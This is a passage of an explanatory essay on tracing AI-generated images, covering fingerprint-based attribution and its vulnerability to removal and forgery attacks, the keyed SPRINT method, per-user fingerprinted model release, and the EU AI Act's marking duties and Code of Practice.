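Accuracy varied widely between generators. With ten registered images, they recognised 98.5% of images from BigGAN, the only GAN in the set, but 23.6% of those from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 13.1% of those from Wukong, a Chinese text-to-image model. When they asked only whether an image was real, from a GAN, from Midjourney or from another diffusion model, accuracy rose to 88.7%. On the second collection, WildFake, they reached 62.3%, but only after merging generators with similar traces. One merged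 group contained DALL-E, Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, so an investigator could not use a correct answer there to identify which company's model to look at.

These figures are far below the 99% of 2019, but they don't show that diffusion models leave weaker fingerprints, because ten images is very little to learn from and the pictures in these collections vary much more than faces or bedrooms. In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2026) gave a standard image classifier 1,000 images from each source, and it reached 98.47% on twelve face generators, three of them diffusion models. They then tested how well such classifiers withstand attack.

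### Removal and forgery

Yao and Juarez compared 14 ways of reading inherent fingerprints in images from 12 generators. Six were GANs, three were diffusion models and three were variational autoencoders (another type of image generator), all trained on the same collection of faces. In a removal attack, the attacker alters an image slightly so that the system attributes it to any other generator. In a forgery attack, the attacker chooses which generator the system should attribute it to. The altered images stayed visually close to the originals.

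When attackers had full knowledge of the attribution system, fingerprint removal succeeded more than 80% of the time against 11 of the 14 methods. When they knew only which generators were on the system's list, it succeeded more than half the time against nine. Mild everyday edits, made with no knowledge of the system, succeeded more than half the time against six.

Forgery was harder. Attackers with full knowledge succeeded more than 97% of the time against four methods, but less than 26% of the time against eight others. Attackers who knew only the list never succeeded more than 26% of the time. Success also depended on which generator the attacker wanted to frame. Diffusion models and variational autoencoders were generally harder to hide than GANs but easier to frame.

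The 2019 classifier is not among the 14 methods, although Yao and Juarez cite it. Its closest relative in the test is the image classifier that scored 98.47%, also a convolutional network trained to name the source. The residual-averaging method that Marra and colleagues published in 2018 did take part. Here are five of the 14, with attack success rates:

| Method | Accuracy without attack | Removal, full knowledge | Removal, list only | Forgery, full knowledge | Forgery, list only |
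|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional classifier | 98.47% | 100% | 78.19% | 99.55% | 5.68% |
| Frequency statistics | 94.88% | 100% | 92.74% | 98.92% | 13.95% |
| Song and colleagues, frequencies | 84.21% | 31.08% | 70.56% | 3.31% | 6.66% |
| Marra and colleagues | 66.67% | 100% | 9.55% | 97.85% | 0.50% |
| Song and colleagues, pixels | 63.82% | 91.38% | 2.34% | 16.42% | 0.00% |

The most accurate methods tended to be the easiest to defeat. The two that best resisted an attacker with limited knowledge got about a third of untouched images wrong. An attacker with full knowledge beat the frequency version of Song and colleagues' method 31% of the time, but an attacker who knew less beat it more than twice as often. The lower figure therefore probably reflects a poor attack more than a strong defence.

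Some of the success rates for less informed attackers are probably too high, because Yao and Juarez tried several settings on each image and counted a success if any of them worked. An attacker who cannot run the attribution system would not know which altered copy to use. Still, the rates are so high that this generous counting is unlikely to fully explain them. The test also covers only faces, and its three diffusion models date from 2021 and 2022. The 2019 classifier would probably perform much like the related method, since the two are so similar and noise and compression had already badly affected the classifier.

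Yao and Juarez consider watermarks better suited to adversarial settings because the developer controls the signal. But Meintz and colleagues, who describe their watermark for autoregressive models as robust, report that one purpose-built attack cut its detection rate from 94–99% to 4–18%. They add that the same attack can remove Stable Signature.

### Keeping part of the system secret

Marra and colleagues' method failed completely against an attacker with full knowledge but held up well against one without it. This suggests that keeping something secret could help an attribution system a lot. In *SPRINT*, Yao and Juarez (2025) built an attribution system around that idea.

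A 256×256 colour image consists of 196,608 numbers. For each generator, the investigator uses a secret key to choose 32 of them, then trains a network on that generator's images to predict those 32. The network learns regularities particular to its generator, so its predictions are less accurate on images from other sources. To attribute an image, the investigator runs every generator's network and picks the one with the smallest error. An attacker who knows the whole procedure but not the key cannot tell which numbers the networks predict.

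On the same 12 generators, SPRINT reached 99.17% accuracy. An attacker who knew everything except the key succeeded at removal 0.54% of the time and at forgery 0.10% of the time. SPRINT was also 98.83% accurate at telling apart six versions of StyleGAN2 that differed only in how many training images they had seen and how the developers had varied those images. That fits the 2019 finding that separate training runs leave different traces.

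Secrecy helps against removal only if it changes the task. When Yao and Juarez hid about half of the 63 measurements in an existing method, its accuracy dropped from 93.57% to 77.09%, and attackers still removed the fingerprint at least 76% of the time. SPRINT tolerates a small leak. Removal succeeded 1.20% of the time with eight of the 32 positions exposed. The rate rose to 16.42% with 16 exposed and 68.90% with all of them, so the investigator must keep the key secret.

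The attackers in these tests also never saw the system's answers, so the low success rates may not hold for a public website where anyone can submit an image and read the verdict. Yao and Juarez tested only face generators, and each generator needs its own network, so they recommend SPRINT for auditing a known set of models rather than for tracing any image on the internet. An auditor could use it to check that a company still runs the model it claims to run. To test this, they trained the system on one version of StyleGAN2 at a time. It accepted 95.0% of images from that version and wrongly accepted 2.2% of images from the other five versions, which it had not seen in training.

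## Responsible release and the rules on marking AI content, 2021–2026

Fritz and his co-authors wanted fingerprints to let companies release powerful generators while keeping some control over how people use them. At the time, cautious developers limited access to their models. In *Responsible Disclosure of Generative Models Using Scalable Fingerprinting*, Yu and colleagues mention that OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages and offered GPT-3 only through an API, an interface to a model that stays on the developer's servers. OpenAI also relied on expensive human labour to review access and monitor use, they write.

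They propose releasing the model in marked copies instead:

1. The developer makes a separate copy, with its own fingerprint, for each user who downloads the model.
2. The developer records who received which fingerprint, and keeps this register private along with the encoder, the decoder and the training data.
3. When a harmful image turns up, the developer decodes its fingerprint and looks up the user.
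4. The developer cuts off that user's access or takes legal action.

They call this "responsible disclosure", meaning the release of a model in a form the developer can trace. In computer security, the phrase usually means reporting a flaw privately before publishing it.

The last step, cutting off access, works for an API, but someone who has downloaded a model already has the weights, so the developer can only refuse them later versions. For downloaded models, that leaves legal action and the hope that users who know about the fingerprint will behave better.

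The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) partly funded both papers through its Semantic Forensics programme. Its Media Forensics programme also supported the 2022 paper.

Fritz made his case to a wider audience in August 2021, in Theobald's article *The battle for the credibility of our data* (2021) on CISPA's website. He expected deepfakes to soon fool AI as well as people, and called for a shift "from passive to active defense mechanisms". His team was still testing how far someone could alter or remove the hidden messages. He said the active methods could withstand current attacks, but that "we cannot achieve any security guarantees" so far. The attack that Meintz and colleagues later reported against Stable Signature suggests that his caution was justified.

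In the same article, Fritz described computing costs and expertise as barriers that still kept most people from making undetectable deepfakes. Open-weight models have since lowered both barriers, because their users don't have to train anything. How to release a model is therefore a more pressing question than it was in 2021.

### What the scheme takes for granted

Yu and colleagues write that responsible developers, unlike malicious users, should be eager to add fingerprints. But fingerprinting takes work and reduces image quality somewhat, and a competitor who skips it can attract users who don't want to be traced. The best reply is that the scheme was meant for developers who would otherwise not release their models at all, and who therefore benefit from a marked release. For other developers, a law can make marking compulsory so that careful ones are not at a disadvantage.

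The 2022 paper assumes that outsiders will not have the encoder, decoder or training data, so it does not consider attacks that need them. The decoder stays secret. A single decoder reads the fingerprints of all the copies, so one leak would expose every copy, and the developer could not recall those already released. But secrecy also forces a newspaper or a court to take the developer's word for what an image contains. The developer could address both problems by keeping the decoder on its own servers, letting outsiders submit images, and limiting the number of queries. Attackers can still learn from the answers, so query limits would only slow them down. A court could also appoint an expert to inspect the decoder.

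This approach assumes that users leave the weights and images alone. Fingerprints in both GANs and diffusion models survived moderate changes to the models' weights, but the researchers who tested this were not trying to remove the fingerprints.

Yu and colleagues considered an attacker who trains a network to strip fingerprints from images. They argue that this attacker would need pairs of images from before and after marking, and could not make them without the encoder. The 2022 method seems to weaken this defence, because its copies of a model make the same picture from the same random input. Someone who downloads the model twice under two names could therefore produce any number of pairs that show one picture with two different fingerprints. Although both images in each pair are marked, the pairs show where the fingerprints sit, which would very likely help an attacker.

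The best defense of marking is that it can be useful without stopping everyone. Many people who make abusive images probably use whatever tool they find without modifying it, and a fingerprint could identify them. This defense weakens once somebody publishes an easy tool for removing the mark.

The people listed in the register have to trust its owner. Anyone who holds it can identify the maker of a fraudulent image, but also the maker of a cartoon mocking a politician. A government could demand the register, or a thief could steal it. The developer could also frame a user, since making a second copy with the same fingerprint takes about five seconds. The 2022 paper's ethics statement covers human subjects and the privacy of the dataset, but not the people listed in the register.

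Even an honestly kept register links an image to a copy of the model rather than to a person, because people share and steal files. Open-weight models also spread through public websites where everyone downloads the same file, which is hard to reconcile with giving each named user a different copy.

Splitting the register could reduce the privacy risk. The developer would keep only account numbers, and an independent body would hold the names and release them on a court's order. This still would not prevent forgery or show who was using the copy, so a match is a good reason to investigate but is not conclusive.

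### Compulsory marking in Europe

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible.

The duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, explains that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the EU market four more months, until 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

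A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how providers can comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission invited companies to sign the final version on 10 June 2026. According to the Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. However, following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

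### How marks in the weights became optional

In *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025) proposed that signatories who release open-weight models add marks "encoded in the weights during model training", which they called structural marking. This was close to Fritz's approach, in which the generator itself also produces the mark. But the draft's purpose was to help other companies build compliant products on these models. One mark per model would be enough for that, without a separate mark for each user.

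The drafters acknowledge in their glossary that the structural marking they propose has "inherently limited" security in downloadable models, because the watermarking key must at least implicitly come with the model. Fritz's scheme partly avoids this problem, since the developer never releases the decoder. But the weights still contain whatever produces the fingerprint, and anyone who has them can generate unlimited marked images to study.

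The requirement did not survive the next draft:

| Topic | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final Code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks in the weights of open-weight models | Mandatory | No separate measure | No separate measure |
| Marking by developers who supply models to other companies | Mandatory | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Adding a watermark during training | Listed as an option | Listed as an option | Not mentioned |
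| Fingerprinting or logging of outputs | Mandatory where necessary | Optional | Optional |

"Mandatory" here means mandatory for companies that sign. In the final Code, "encouraged" means recommended but purely voluntary.

In *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) explain that they made measures voluntary where these went beyond the AI Act. They don't name structural marking, but the explanation fits it, because Article 50(2) applies to providers of AI systems, whereas a set of weights is a model from which someone else may build a system. The law firm Cooley had already pointed out in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the first draft covered open-weight models despite certain exemptions for them in the Act.

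Sub-measure 1.1.2 of the final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, covers watermarks. It gives two examples of how to add one: after generation, or while the model is generating. A generator with Fritz's fingerprints arguably fits the second, because its weights put the mark into each image as they produce it. The list of examples is also not exhaustive, so a company can add marks through training but doesn't have to.

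This leaves a gap where Fritz's scheme would be most useful. A company that builds an image service on a downloaded model must mark the output, and can do so after generation. Someone who runs the same model at home can skip that step, and the images will carry no mark unless the model's weights produce one.

There is no good evidence that Fritz influenced the Code, although structural marking resembles his work. The part of the final text on marking cites no research papers.

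### Two meanings of "fingerprinting"

"Fingerprinting" means different things in the Code and in Fritz's papers. In the Code, it means reducing a piece of content to a short summary, or perceptual hash, that stays recognisable after the content is edited. A provider can store the hash of every image its system makes and later check whether a new image matches one of them, without changing the image or the model. The provider needs access to each image to do this, so the method cannot cover images that people make privately with downloaded weights.

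Under Sub-measure 1.1.3, this kind of fingerprinting is optional and not sufficient by itself. Providers who use it must record only outputs and let users control what is logged and how long it is kept.

Fritz's artificial fingerprints are closer to what the Code calls a watermark, a hidden marker within the content that survives alteration. Signatories must generally add both a watermark and digitally signed metadata (information attached to the file) to images. The inherent fingerprints of his 2019 paper fall under "forensic detection", which needs no prior marking. Bontcheva and colleagues made forensic detection optional because they did not consider it mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. Their judgment supports Fritz's case for moving to active methods, at least for now.

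The Code also differs from Fritz's scheme in what must be identified. Each signatory must let people check whether its system generated or altered a piece of content. This usually reveals the company as well, and the Code encourages providers to record their name, the system's name and the time of generation in the metadata, but they do not have to identify the user. Fritz's scheme identifies the copy and, through the register, the person who received it. A company could probably put a copy number in its watermark and still follow the Code, but data protection law would then matter a great deal for its register.

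### Public detectors and robustness

In Fritz's scheme, the developer keeps the decoder private and checks images itself. Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, signatories must offer a free detection tool, although smaller providers may charge heavy users. The general public must have access to the tool if they may see the content.

A company can meet this requirement without publishing its decoder, because the Code allows a cloud service as well as downloadable software or a public specification. But an attacker can still check an image against the service and keep editing it until the service no longer recognises it, so the Code encourages query limits. It also requires unlimited free access for groups such as researchers, journalists and law enforcement, which makes it harder to apply strict limits to everyone.

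The second draft included a different way to reconcile secrecy with public checking. Images would have carried a secure watermark and a publicly readable one that pointed to the right detector. The drafters exempted the public watermark from the requirement to resist attacks. Under the final Code, signatories must arrange for detectors to work together by 2 February 2027, and a public watermark of this kind is only one of several ways to do so.

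Measure 3.3, on robustness, requires signatories to ensure that their methods withstand ordinary processing, including compression, added noise, cropping, rotation, mirroring, screenshots, printing and scanning, and filming an image on a screen. Fritz and his co-authors based their working ranges only on blur, noise, compression and cropping, so their results don't show that either method would meet this requirement.

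Signatories must assess how well their marks resist deliberate attacks, such as removing a mark or copying it onto other content. This is a weaker duty than ensuring that the mark survives, and both duties apply only as far as is technically feasible. Bontcheva and colleagues set no minimum score. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may use their own, and they may test the watermark and metadata together rather than separately. A minimum score might have been impossible to meet, given how well removal attacks have worked in research, but without one outsiders will find it hard to tell a strong watermark from a weak one.

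### Who has signed

The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, 103 of whom had signed the part on marking. They include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image generators. Some companies apply their marks beyond Europe. In August, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic had done this after signing.

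Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI are not on the list, although all three have developed well-known image generators. Article 50(2) still applies to the systems they provide in the EU, but they will have to show another way that their marking complies.
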